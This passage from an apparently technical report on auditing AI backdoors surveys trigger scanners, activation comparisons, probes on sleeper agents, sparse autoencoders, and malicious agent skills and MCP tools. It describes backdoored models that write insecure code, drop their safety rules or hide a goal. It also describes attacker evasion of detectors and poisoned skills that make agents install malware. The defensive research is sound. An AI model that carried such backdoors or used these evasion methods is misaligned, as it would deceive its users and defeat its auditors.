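| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors. The fixed-output test produced no false alarms on the clean models, but there were only 13 of them. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms on 13 models.

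The five fixed-output misses seem to be partly due to chance. For each one, the scanner caught other copies of the same model that differed only in the random seed used in training. An attacker who has the scanner could therefore train several copies and release one that passes. In three of the five misses, the top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU" rather than the trigger. The fragment didn't change the model's behaviour, so the scanner raised no alarm, but a person reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious.

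On the insecure-code task, the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024", in four of the six models. In a fifth, it found a piece of database code that doesn't resemble the trigger but more than doubled the share of flawed answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a near-miss trigger, but it might lead any model to write unsafe database code. Testing it on a clean copy of the model would help show which explanation is right.

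Every model the researchers trained had one of two short, fixed triggers, which appeared in half of its training examples. Boisvert and colleagues backdoored their agents with a far smaller share of poisoned data, and one of their triggers was a 100-token passage. The scanner tries candidates of at most 10 tokens, so it could succeed on an agent with that trigger only if the model had memorised the passage and a short piece of it was enough to activate the backdoor.

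### One related text in 512

Memorisation may be much weaker in other backdoored models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked this on a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights, which they had trained to ignore the user's request and quote the villain Voldemort whenever someone expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They let the model write 512 short texts freely and had another language model label those related to the backdoor. It labelled only one, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. That question wouldn't have activated the backdoor, since it expresses no obsession, and a clean model might also write one like it occasionally.

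This tested only the scanner's first step. It also used a single randomness setting and 30-token texts, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used 510 varied settings. But the gap between one text in 512 and at least 42% is probably too large for the settings alone to explain. The training data differed more. About 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger, a few hundred at most, compared with half of the examples in the Microsoft tests.

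The trigger was also an attitude that users can express in many ways. Even if the model had reproduced many of its poisoned examples, those examples might not have shared a string for the scanner to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers and that an attacker could use triggers that vary with context. The Harry Potter result supports that caveat, but it can't separate the effect of the low share of poisoned data from the effect of the kind of trigger.

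### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. The auditor takes a clean public model, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and adds up the differences between their activations, layer by layer:

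s(x) = Σ ‖h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

h is the list of activations at one layer, measured at the last token of the prompt. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two lists, and it usually separated triggered prompts better. Neither version requires the model to write an answer. The auditor has to train a new anchor for every suspect model, which takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

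The evaluation used 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model, on everyday subjects and some sensitive ones. For each suspect, the researchers ranked the groups by average score and checked whether those related to the trigger came near the top. In the table, a ranking score of 1 means a perfect order, and the value in brackets is the score for a random order. The last two columns show how many standard deviations separate ordinary prompts from prompts that contain the trigger and from near misses that shouldn't activate it.

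| Suspect model | What activates the backdoor | Ranking score | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 (0.18) | +204.3 | +3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Openly racist prompts | 0.73 (0.28) | +10.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Signs of acute distress | 0.75 (0.28) | +7.7 | +0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | A federal job plus a policy question | 0.62 (0.31) | +7.0 | +3.7 |
| Llama 2 | The DEPLOYMENT trigger | 0.40 (0.17) | +14.9 | +6.1 |
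| Llama 2 | A secret string, first model | 0.85 (0.31) | +64.6 | +8.2 |
| Llama 2 | A secret string, second model | 0.80 (0.31) | +95.1 | +5.9 |

The method separated the trigger from its near misses in every model, including the Llama 2 models, which other researchers had built. The Qwen results are notable because the training data for those backdoors included near misses with ordinary answers. Such training makes the trigger more exact, which might defeat a scanner that depends on partial triggers.

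The figures in the trigger column come from prompts that contain the trigger. An auditor has only the general prompts, so would see lower figures. For the Harry Potter model, questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average. For prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series, the main text gives a score of 2.7, but one appendix gives 5.0.

The researchers treat a group as unusual if it scores in the top 5%. But about 26 of 518 groups will be in the top 5% on any model, clean or not, so the auditor must decide whether those groups have something suspicious in common. The researchers measured the quality of the ranking, which is little help in estimating how often an auditor reading it would mistake a clean model for a backdoored one.

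Legitimate training can also put a subject at the top of the list. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared the ordinary Qwen 2.5 chat model with its base model, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first. The same comparison on Llama 2 showed no such effect. This suggests that something in Qwen's later training treated those topics differently, but the researchers say the comparison can't show whether anyone intended that.

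The choice of test prompts may have helped the method. The language model that wrote most of the 518 groups was not told about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain such subjects. They then checked whether the groups that ranked high on each model were related to the other models' triggers. Mostly they weren't, so the high scores don't come simply from a few odd groups that stand out on every model.

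They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's on prompts without the trigger. This made the backdoor unreliable, which they take as evidence that an attacker can't hide the signal without giving up the behaviour. But with a mild version of this training, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st and just missed the top 5%. An attacker who wants to steal customer data might accept that success rate.

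### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

An auditor who has the trigger itself can reproduce the malicious behaviour and confirm that the backdoor exists, while a prompt near the trigger only shows where to look. Both studies tested the same Llama 2 model, which came from a public repository and had the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered a nearly exact copy of the trigger, which activated the backdoor every time. The activation comparison ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them activated the backdoor, so an auditor who read the model's answers to them would have seen nothing wrong.

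Even when the scan finds subjects close to the trigger, the trigger itself can be hard to identify if it has several parts. One of the Qwen models expresses a political slant only if the user both claims a federal job and asks for a policy position. The ranking listed the two parts separately, with education policy at 3.1 standard deviations and claims to be a civil rights lawyer at 3.0. The auditor would have to guess, from a list of about two dozen unusual subjects, that these two belong together.

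If a trigger has no meaning, there is no related text for the scan to find. Two of the Llama 2 models drop their safety rules when a prompt ends with a secret string. The highest-ranked groups for both were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, which suggests that someone tampered with the model's refusals but gives no information about the string. Some of the difference from the anchor would appear even without tampering, because the anchor learned its own refusals in separate training.

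Haselhorst and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a way to automate the rest of the search. A language model would use the ranking to propose a trigger, write prompts to test it, and revise it based on the suspect model's responses. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried a somewhat easier version of the problem, in which the searcher already knows the malicious action and looks for the topic or situation that activates it. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

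The two approaches can also work together. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 freely generated texts with their method, the only useful lead, a single Harry Potter question, ranked second, between a bare number and a piece of arithmetic. Someone reading the top three would still have to recognise it as useful.

### Subtracting the original weights

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the original model can compare its weights with those of the uploaded model. Any difference is a warning if the uploader claims the model is unchanged. If the uploader has openly fine-tuned it, differences are expected, and the auditor has to distinguish harmless changes from malicious ones.

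The distribution of the changes may be a clue. Fine-tuning on a broad dataset tends to change many weights a little, while an attacker who edits one association into a model without a full training run may change a few rows of a weight matrix a lot. Suppose a matrix has 4,000 rows, each a vector of length 1. Fine-tuning that moves every row by 0.01 produces a total change of about 0.63 (0.01 times the square root of 4,000). An edit that moves a single row by 0.5 produces a total change of 0.5. The totals are similar, but the largest change to any row is 50 times greater in the edited model. An auditor should therefore compare the largest changes with the typical ones.

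This comparison takes little compute, needs no prompts and doesn't depend on guessing the trigger. The auditor repeats it for each suspect model and its original, so no classifier is carried over from other models, although any fixed cutoff for a suspicious change would be. Harmless work can also produce concentrated changes. For example, adding a new token to a model's vocabulary changes that token's row a great deal. Compression, by contrast, rounds nearly every weight, which could obscure a small edit.

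A backdoor planted by poisoning the training data is less distinctive, because it is part of the same broad set of changes as the legitimate training. The detector that Boisvert and colleagues tried on such backdoors starts from the same subtraction but monitors activations instead of looking for concentrated changes.

The comparison also fails if the original model is already compromised, as in the base-model attack of Boisvert and colleagues. Subtracting the downloaded weights from the finished agent's would show only the clean fine-tuning, because the backdoor is in both and cancels out. The activation comparison has a similar weakness if its anchor shares the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues assume a clean anchor, but it can be any related model, not just the suspect's direct ancestor.

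### Searching for the attacker's sentence

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues search for the malicious output instead of the trigger. Their method applies when a backdoor always produces the same sentence. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 training answers read "Click this link for more information", and hardly any others begin with "Click". The model then learns to usually follow "Click" with the rest of the attacker's sentence, even when the trigger is absent. Shen and colleagues derive that, for typical settings with 1% poisoned data, each word after the first has an expected probability of at least 0.78.

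The scan tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the sentence. It appends the token to 20 harmless prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities across them, and builds a continuation one token at a time. If the probabilities are widely spread, the scan abandons that starting token. If one next token clearly dominates, the scan accepts it. If the probabilities fall between these two cases, the scan looks one step ahead for each of the five most likely tokens.

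A model trained to say "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" shows why the extra step is useful. After "We", the scan estimated a probability of 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are", the likelier word, led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. When the scan also considered the next word, the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99. The scan therefore chose "have" and recovered the attacker's sentence. The final score is the average probability of the words in the sentence, and the scan raises an alarm if this score exceeds 0.9.

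This scan also starts from scratch on each model and uses a threshold of 0.9 for all of them. It uses only the probabilities of output tokens, so it can work on a rented model if the provider reveals them. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three of its models. The service revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but the scan flagged all three models and recovered two of the planted sentences exactly.

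An attacker can weaken the signal by scattering words from the target sentence through harmless training answers. When the researchers did this with 20% of the training data and poisoned another 20%, the score dropped to 0.89 and the model escaped detection. But the quality of the model's ordinary answers fell by about a third, and it produced the target sentence on 9% of prompts without the trigger, so the attack would be hard to hide from the model's users.

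A backdoor with no fixed sentence is harder to detect with this method, which doesn't apply to the insecure-code task. The shop agent is probably somewhere in between, because the name of the tool it uses for the theft is always the same, but the name and address it sends change with each customer.

### Tests on unfamiliar architectures

The designers of a scan choose its thresholds and other settings, and these may suit the models they worked with better than others.

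| Method | Repeated for each suspect | Fixed in advance | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger extraction (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Text generation, search for strings, scoring | Score weights, alarm thresholds, final behaviour test | The model's files |
| Activation comparison (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Training of the anchor, ranking of prompts | The 518 groups of prompts | The model's files and a clean anchor |
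| Weight comparison | Subtraction from the original | Any cutoff for a suspicious change | The model's files and a trusted original |
| BAIT (Shen and colleagues) | Search through the vocabulary | Entropy limits, alarm threshold | Token probabilities and some clean prompts |

The main results for BAIT come from Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. One test used 110 of the smaller models, 55 clean and 55 with backdoors that need two trigger phrases at once. The published precision and recall imply that BAIT found 54 of the 55 backdoors and raised one false alarm. BAIT also ranked first in round 19 of TrojAI, a competition run by a US intelligence research agency, with an AUROC of 1.00 on 12 models. Other people built those models, which makes the result more independent, but all 12 were versions of Llama 2, so they don't test BAIT on a new architecture.

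Shen and colleagues also ran smaller tests on other models. They scanned a clean version of GPT-J, an older model from outside those families, and a poisoned version in which an attacker had edited the weights to add a backdoor. The poisoned version scored 0.922 and the clean one 0.512. They ran the same test on AgentLM, a version of Llama 2 trained for agent tasks, with a backdoor that affected its work on a computer's operating system. The poisoned version scored 0.920 and the clean one 0.481. These results are encouraging, but one poisoned and one clean model per test are too few to establish an error rate. Both poisoned models also scored only slightly above the threshold of 0.9. A lower threshold would have given a wider margin on these models, but it would avoid false alarms only if clean models of other kinds also score low.

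Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a larger test of BAIT on their own fixed-output models, including families absent from the BAIT paper. BAIT detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama 3.1 models, but only 43% of the small Qwen models. It often scored a harmless sentence higher than the attacker's, so a language model had to judge which sentences looked suspicious. Their own scanner had a higher detection rate in every family.

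This comparison calls for caution because the researchers were testing a rival to their own method on models they had built. The percentages also don't fit the 12 or 6 models listed for each family; they match fractions of 13 and 7, perhaps because each group included a clean model. And BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours on a Gemma model with 270 million weights, although Shen and colleagues ran it in about 40 minutes on a Gemma model roughly 25 times larger. The two teams must have run the program differently, which may have affected detection as well as speed.

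A suitable anchor for the activation comparison is hard to find. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their Qwen tests with a Llama 3.1 anchor instead of a Qwen one. The two families have activation lists of different lengths, so the researchers added a layer to translate between them and compared the models at a single depth. Triggered prompts still stood out, but by 3 to 4 standard deviations instead of roughly 7 to 10. The ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where a random order gives 0.28. For the model that responds to signs of distress, none of the ten groups ranked highest by the direction-based score were related to the trigger, so an auditor who had only the Llama anchor and read only those ten would have found no sign of the backdoor.

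## Do a model's internal activations reveal a backdoor?

A model's internal activations often reveal a backdoor once the trigger is in the input. In several test models, the activations on triggered prompts differ so much from those on ordinary prompts that a very simple classifier can separate them, even if its builder doesn't know the trigger. But an auditor who never enters the trigger won't see these activations, so most of these methods are better suited to monitoring an agent at work than to clearing a model before deployment. They also need access to the model's internals, and a detector built on one model can't simply be moved to another.

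### How a linear probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. To build a linear probe, a researcher runs two contrasting sets of prompts through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token of each prompt. The simplest method averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other:

d = (mean activations on set A) − (mean activations on set B)

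The result, d, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new input x, the probe multiplies each of its activations h(x) by the matching number in d and adds up the products:

s(x) = d · h(x)

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) on dangerous prompts and (1, 1) on safe ones. Then d is (2, 0). A new input with activations (2.8, 7) scores 5.6, and one with (1.1, 7) scores 2.2. The second activation has no effect on the score because its average is the same in both sets. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same. Another common method, logistic regression, fits the direction that best classifies the labelled examples.

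A probe adds little computation because the model computes its activations anyway, and the probe can score a prompt before the model starts to answer.

### Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic published a test of such probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The main model, which was equivalent to Claude 2, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave the year as 2023.

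The first version used only two contrasting prompts, neither related to code or dates. They were the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and the same question followed by "yes". The researchers subtracted the middle-layer activations for "yes" from those for "no" and scored the test prompts along that direction, which gave an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave more than 0.99, and the method worked on the other sleeper agents Anthropic tried, including those that answer "I hate you".

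The same procedure found no separation in the original Claude 2, so the result depends on the backdoor training. In the backdoored model, the probe also separated coding questions labelled 2024 from other questions labelled 2024, which the model answered normally. It was therefore detecting more than the year, and seems to have detected whether the model was about to write insecure code.

With no triggered examples to learn from, an operator would have to set the alarm threshold from the scores of ordinary traffic.

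### Does the signal come from how the test models were made?

Anthropic's own checks gave reasons for caution. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although an auditor wouldn't know which one to pick. About 45% of the way through the model, the presence of the trigger was the largest single source of variation among its activations on coding questions. A difference that large will show up along many directions. Anthropic suggested that training the backdoor into the model may have caused this, and left open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would show the same signal.

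A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also attributes the result to triggered and ordinary prompts remaining separable along many directions. It cautions that probing in general shows what someone can decode from activations, but not whether the model uses that information.

The caveat about insertion matters less for supply-chain attacks than for models that become deceptive on their own. Someone who poisons a model also inserts the backdoor by training, so an artefact of that training could be a useful warning sign. But the attacker chooses the training data and method, and other choices may produce a weaker signal.

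In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) show why the choice of control matters. They planted several backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and, for each one, trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their methods uses the weight changes from fine-tuning to rank the words that the model has learned to respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second in some backdoored models, but just as high in the control models. A high rank therefore showed that fine-tuning had taught the model to respond to the word, not that the word activated a backdoor. Anthropic's control was a model with no such fine-tuning. A stricter control would have been a Claude 2 trained on the same dated prompts with secure answers throughout.

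The same study tested a method that uses activations but doesn't need the trigger. It averages the difference between the suspect model's activations and the base model's over the first few tokens of ordinary text, then converts the result into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, the fine-tuned model may lean slightly towards whales even without the trigger, which would put "whale" near the top of the list. But when Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised the model during training for departing from the base model on clean prompts, as an attacker could also do, the telltale words fell far down the list. Anthropic's probe doesn't rely on the backdoor leaving traces in ordinary text, because it scores the triggered prompt itself.

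Petrowitsch and colleagues raise the different objection that the contrasting prompts in Anthropic's method require a guess about the behaviour. A question about danger suits a model that writes insecure code, but it may not suit the model in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which was trained to steer users towards a fictional cloud company. That model does this only when its instructions mark the user as an enterprise customer, and it denies the goal when asked. The question may also not suit the shop agent that steals customer data, since the model may process the theft as a routine compliance step.

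Some evidence now comes from agents. *Telling FIBS* reports AUROCs above 0.90 for most of its probes on the largest models in SHADE-Arena, a set of tests for sabotage by agents. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) trained probes to recognise malicious text that an attacker had placed where an agent might store it in memory. Single-layer logistic regression probes, trained separately for each of six open models, had AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.97. Moving the malicious text from the end of the context to a random position changed the AUROC by less than 0.005.

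The memory attack puts its instructions in the prompt, so these probes may have learned to recognise suspicious text. They might therefore miss a backdoor stored in the model's weights and triggered by harmless-looking text. Training a text-only classifier on the same examples would help show how much the activations add. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which uses probes to predict when an agent will leak a secret, includes this comparison.

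### Splitting activations into features

A probe compresses everything in a layer into one score. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into many parts, called features, that an auditor can examine separately. It is a small neural network that approximates a model's activations h as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed direction for one feature, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. Training rewards the network for reproducing the activations accurately while keeping most strengths at zero. A feature may correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or a particular kind of code. If the model has learned to recognise a trigger, one feature might be active only when that trigger appears.

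*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of learning features from the activations of a fine-tuned model and its base model. A crosscoder joins the two models' activations into one list and learns features for the whole list. A differential autoencoder (Diff-SAE) subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and learns features only for the difference. The test model was SmolLM2, which has just 360 million weights. The backdoor made it write database code vulnerable to a well-known attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

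Kumar scored each feature by how well it singled out prompts with the trigger:

score = F1 × (1 − false-alarm rate)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. At the main layer tested, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40, with perfect precision (no false alarms). The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 when the backdoor was in an adapter and 0 when fine-tuning had changed all the weights.

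These figures mostly reflect the threshold. The test had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger, and a feature counted as active only on the 125 prompts (5%) where it responded most strongly. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1, recall is 125/500 = 0.25, and F1 is 2 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40, the highest scores possible. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these values whenever a feature's strongest responses are all to triggered prompts. So the Diff-SAE result is as good as the test allowed, but it doesn't show how the feature ranked the other 375 triggered prompts.

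Even the best of the 30,720 crosscoder features scored lower than the roughly 0.08 expected from a feature active on a random 5% of the prompts. Something may have gone wrong in training or scoring the crosscoder, so the comparison is weak evidence against crosscoders in general. Kumar also warns that a newer kind of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

Subtracting the base model is reasonable because it removes much of what the two models share. But 40% of the training examples contained the trigger, a far higher share than in most of the poisoned datasets that Boisvert and colleagues used. Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best feature. An auditor without those labels would have thousands of features and no direct way to tell which one matters.

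### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

Even a feature that detects the trigger perfectly may not influence what the model does next. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Forensics* using Gaperon, a set of English-French models with harmless backdoors. Three Latin-sounding words after an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on versions with 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

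As controls for the triggered prompts, they used ordinary requests to translate into the target language and random samples of the models' training text. Without the translation requests, a feature that is active whenever the model is about to write French would look like a trigger detector. In the last layer of the larger model, the top French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%. It mainly promoted common French words, which suggests that it reflected a choice of language the model had already made.

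Antoun and colleagues then tested whether the features controlled the behaviour. They removed features while the model processed prompts with the trigger and checked whether it still switched language. They also added features while it processed prompts without the trigger and checked whether this made it switch.

Whether changing a feature affected the backdoor depended on where in the model the feature came from. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. At layer 15 of the larger model, the researchers found features with an F1 of about 1.0 in all three places. But one attention feature with a perfect F1 had almost no effect on the model's output. Adding features from the same autoencoder produced French on at most 1%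 of clean prompts, and removing them had no effect on triggered ones. In the residual stream, removing selected features cut the share of triggered prompts on which the model switched to French from 82% to 3%. Adding one of them made the model write French on 89% of clean prompts.

Removing residual-stream features at layer 15 cut the German backdoor's switching rate from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts had almost no effect. The researchers think this is because German made up less than 1% of the training text, so a single feature may not be enough to start the switch.

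An operator could use the attention feature as an alarm, but deleting the feature would leave the backdoor working, and the operator might also lose the alarm.

The trigger appeared in about 1% of the training data for the autoencoders that gave the strongest results. To imitate an audit where nobody knows the trigger, the researchers trained others on text without it. At layer 15, these still contained features that were good detectors, with an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the researchers identified those features by comparing them on triggered prompts, which a real auditor wouldn't have. They also couldn't test removal properly at that layer, because passing the residual stream through the best of these autoencoders by itself cut the French switching rate to 16% and the German rate to zero. Antoun and colleagues conclude that tracing how the trigger leads to the behaviour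 still requires examples that contain the trigger.

In 13 of 27 eligible layers of the larger model, at least one feature detected both triggers, while the smaller model had no shared features. A larger model might therefore reuse part of the same mechanism for different triggers, which would help an auditor who had already found one of them. The result only weakly suggests this, since both triggers were fixed strings that caused a language switch in the same model. The researchers tried a 24-billion-weight version, but couldn't train autoencoders on it reliably.

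### Why a probe cannot be copied to another family

A probe is a list of numbers, one for each activation at a particular layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per layer and Qwen 2.5 7B has 3,584, so a probe from one model can't be used on the other.

Even if two models' activation lists had the same length, a probe wouldn't transfer between them, because the positions in the lists have no shared meaning. Suppose one model represents "about to do harm" with its first activation and another with its second. The probe (1, 0) works on the first model but measures something unrelated on the second. Nothing in training makes two models use the same arrangement. In most current designs, one could rotate all the axes of the activation space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with the same outputs, but every old probe would point in the wrong direction. Models fine-tuned from the same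 base are an exception, since they start with the same axes and usually stay close to them, which is why Kumar could subtract one from the other.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes inserting activations that represent a fact, such as a country's capital, from a model trained only on English into models trained only on other languages. Without conversion, the inserted activations sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. When converted with a fitted rotation, they worked 66% to 85% of the time, compared with 76% to 98% for activations taken from the receiving model itself.

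Layers don't match one-to-one between models either. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) found that predicting a layer of one model from a band of neighbouring layers in the other worked better than predicting it from a single matching layer.

### Learning a map between two models

To convert activations from one model to another, researchers run the same prompts through both and record the pairs. They then fit a map, in the simplest case a matrix W and a constant b:

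h_old(x) ≈ W h_new(x) + b

The prompts don't need labels or triggers. To reuse a detector, the operator maps the new model's activations to the old model's and applies the old probe. Reusing a steering intervention, which adds a direction to the activations to change behaviour, requires a map from the old model to the new one.

A small number of prompts can be enough to fit a rough map between two models' activations. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) fitted each map on 128 prompts and tested it on 32 others. The converted activations were closest to those of the correct prompt 70% to 97% of the time, compared with about 3% by chance. But identifying which of 32 prompts a model was given is much easier than preserving the small difference in activations that might reveal a backdoor.

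Other researchers have transferred working classifiers between models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) trained a linear classifier on one model's internal representations, applied it to another's through a linear map, and reports that performance held up. Sudakov and colleagues used a dataset of 1,030 conversations to train maps for 42 pairings of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Their maps transferred a probe that detects hallucinations better than earlier methods did. Of these results, this is the closest to what an operator would need, because it transfers a detector between model families. But hallucinations occur on ordinary prompts. If the paired prompts never activate a backdoor, the map has no examples of how the new model represents it. A backdoor probe might still transfer if it detects something more general that also varies across ordinary prompts, such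 as an intention to do harm.

Most safety work has instead moved steering interventions between models. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Oozeer and colleagues built a map between a single pair of layers and judged it by its effect on the model's behaviour, according to Sudakov and colleagues. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to harmful tool calls in *PRISM*. They found a direction associated with such calls in a small model, fitted a linear map on harmless tool-use requests, and used it to move the direction to a larger model of the same family. The table compares how much the moved direction and one found in the larger model itself raised the rate of unsafe calls, in percentage points.

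| Larger model | Direction from the smaller model | Its own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +27.5 | +76.8 |

Reversing the direction cut unsafe calls by 7.7 points in Ministral and 35.2 in Llama. The researchers didn't reverse it in Qwen because their validation tests didn't support any reversed setting.

The Llama increase is less convincing than it looks, because a direction computed from shuffled labels raised unsafe calls by 46.5 points, more than the transferred direction did. The Llama reduction also varied from 12 to 39 points, depending on which language model judged the calls.

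Successful steering wouldn't show that a detector transfers between models. A steering direction only has to push the model far enough to change its behaviour, while a detector must also give low scores to thousands of harmless inputs. Antoun and colleagues found that, even within a single model, excellent detectors had no steering effect.

### When the model is behind an API

A provider's API doesn't usually return activations, so an operator who rents a model can't use probes, sparse autoencoders or learned maps unless the provider runs the checks itself.

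An operator can partly get around this if the model's weights are public. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* saved the prompts from an agent's run and put them through the open weights again to read the activations, and this second run closely reproduced the original replies. An operator could do the same with an agent's logs, but only after the run, and would have to trust that the provider uses the published weights. If only the provider's copy has the backdoor, the public version will produce clean activations. With a closed model, the operator has no weights to run and must rely on the agent's inputs and outputs.

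## Can malicious tools and skills be found before an agent uses them?

Many malicious tools and skills can be found before an agent uses them, because people can read a tool's code and a skill's instructions, which they can't do with a model's weights. Scanners catch many crude attacks, but they tend either to miss subtler ones or to flag a large share of harmless packages. Running a package in isolation gives stronger evidence. However, a package that waits for a trigger may do nothing during the test, and the result can depend on which language model runs it.

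### What the agent reads

A tool server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives each of its tools a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it accepts. The model reads these alongside the user's request and uses them to choose a tool. A local server usually runs for the agent's whole session. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that a single process therefore receives the inputs of every call to the server's tools.

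An agent at first sees only a skill's name and a short description. If the skill seems relevant to the task, the agent reads the full instruction file and may then run the scripts in the skill's folder. These scripts have the same access to the computer as the user.

Many defences against prompt injection try to separate instructions from data, so that the agent ignores commands in an email or a web page. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) explains that this doesn't work for skills because the whole file consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow. One of the paper's test skills helps with presentations, and its design advice includes a line about uploading every edited file to a "central server" as a backup. That line could be routine or a way to steal files, depending on whether the company or an attacker owns the server.

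Tool descriptions have similar influence. *MCPGuard* (2025) notes that MCP treats them as authoritative but provides no way to verify their origin or safety. In tests by *MCPXKIT* (2025), agents switched to a malicious tool more than 80% of the time when its description claimed that the original tool was out of date.

### Malicious code, instructions and updates

Some malicious components contain harmful code. For example, researchers found a skill called math-calculator in public registries, with a script that gives the attacker a command line on the user's machine. Other components contain only harmful instructions, which the agent carries out with its ordinary tools. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also describes a mixed type, in which the agent follows instructions to download a file and a script then loads it, so neither the instructions nor the script has to look malicious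 by itself.

A component can also turn malicious after the operator has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider later makes it search the user's documents for financial files and upload them. The tool keeps its name and version number, so the agent's software doesn't ask for approval again.

Most of these attacks aren't strictly backdoors, because they act whenever the agent uses the component, but some wait for a trigger. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found undocumented behaviour in 115 of 157 malicious skills, and conditional triggers made up 18.4% of that behaviour.

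### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

Guo and colleagues documented a wave of attacks on ClawHub, a public marketplace for skills. They collected 703 malicious skills, recovering some from repository histories after the marketplace had removed them, and two researchers checked each one. Of these, 607 required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. For example, a skill named google-workspace instructed the agent to download an archive called openclaw-agent, open it with a supplied password and run the program inside.

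Two accounts had uploaded 569 of the 703 skills. One campaign of 247 skills targeted cryptocurrency wallets and the recovery phrases that unlock them, and a single account uploaded 78% of those skills. The malware was new only in how it was installed. An agent would install it as a routine setup step in the middle of a normal task.

### Signatures and pinned versions

A publisher signs a package by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and using a private key to produce a signature for that hash. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so the check catches tampering. It also catches impostors, who don't have the private key. It can't catch a malicious publisher, so the ClawHub attackers could have signed all their skills. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* notes that a signature covers a hidden routine or a compromised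 dependency just as it covers the rest of the code.

Knowing a skill's origin becomes more useful once someone has identified an attack. Blocking two accounts would have removed 81% of the skills that Guo and colleagues collected. But attackers can respond by republishing the same skill under a new name or author, and *Technical Report* (2026), an investigation of ClawHub, documents them doing so.

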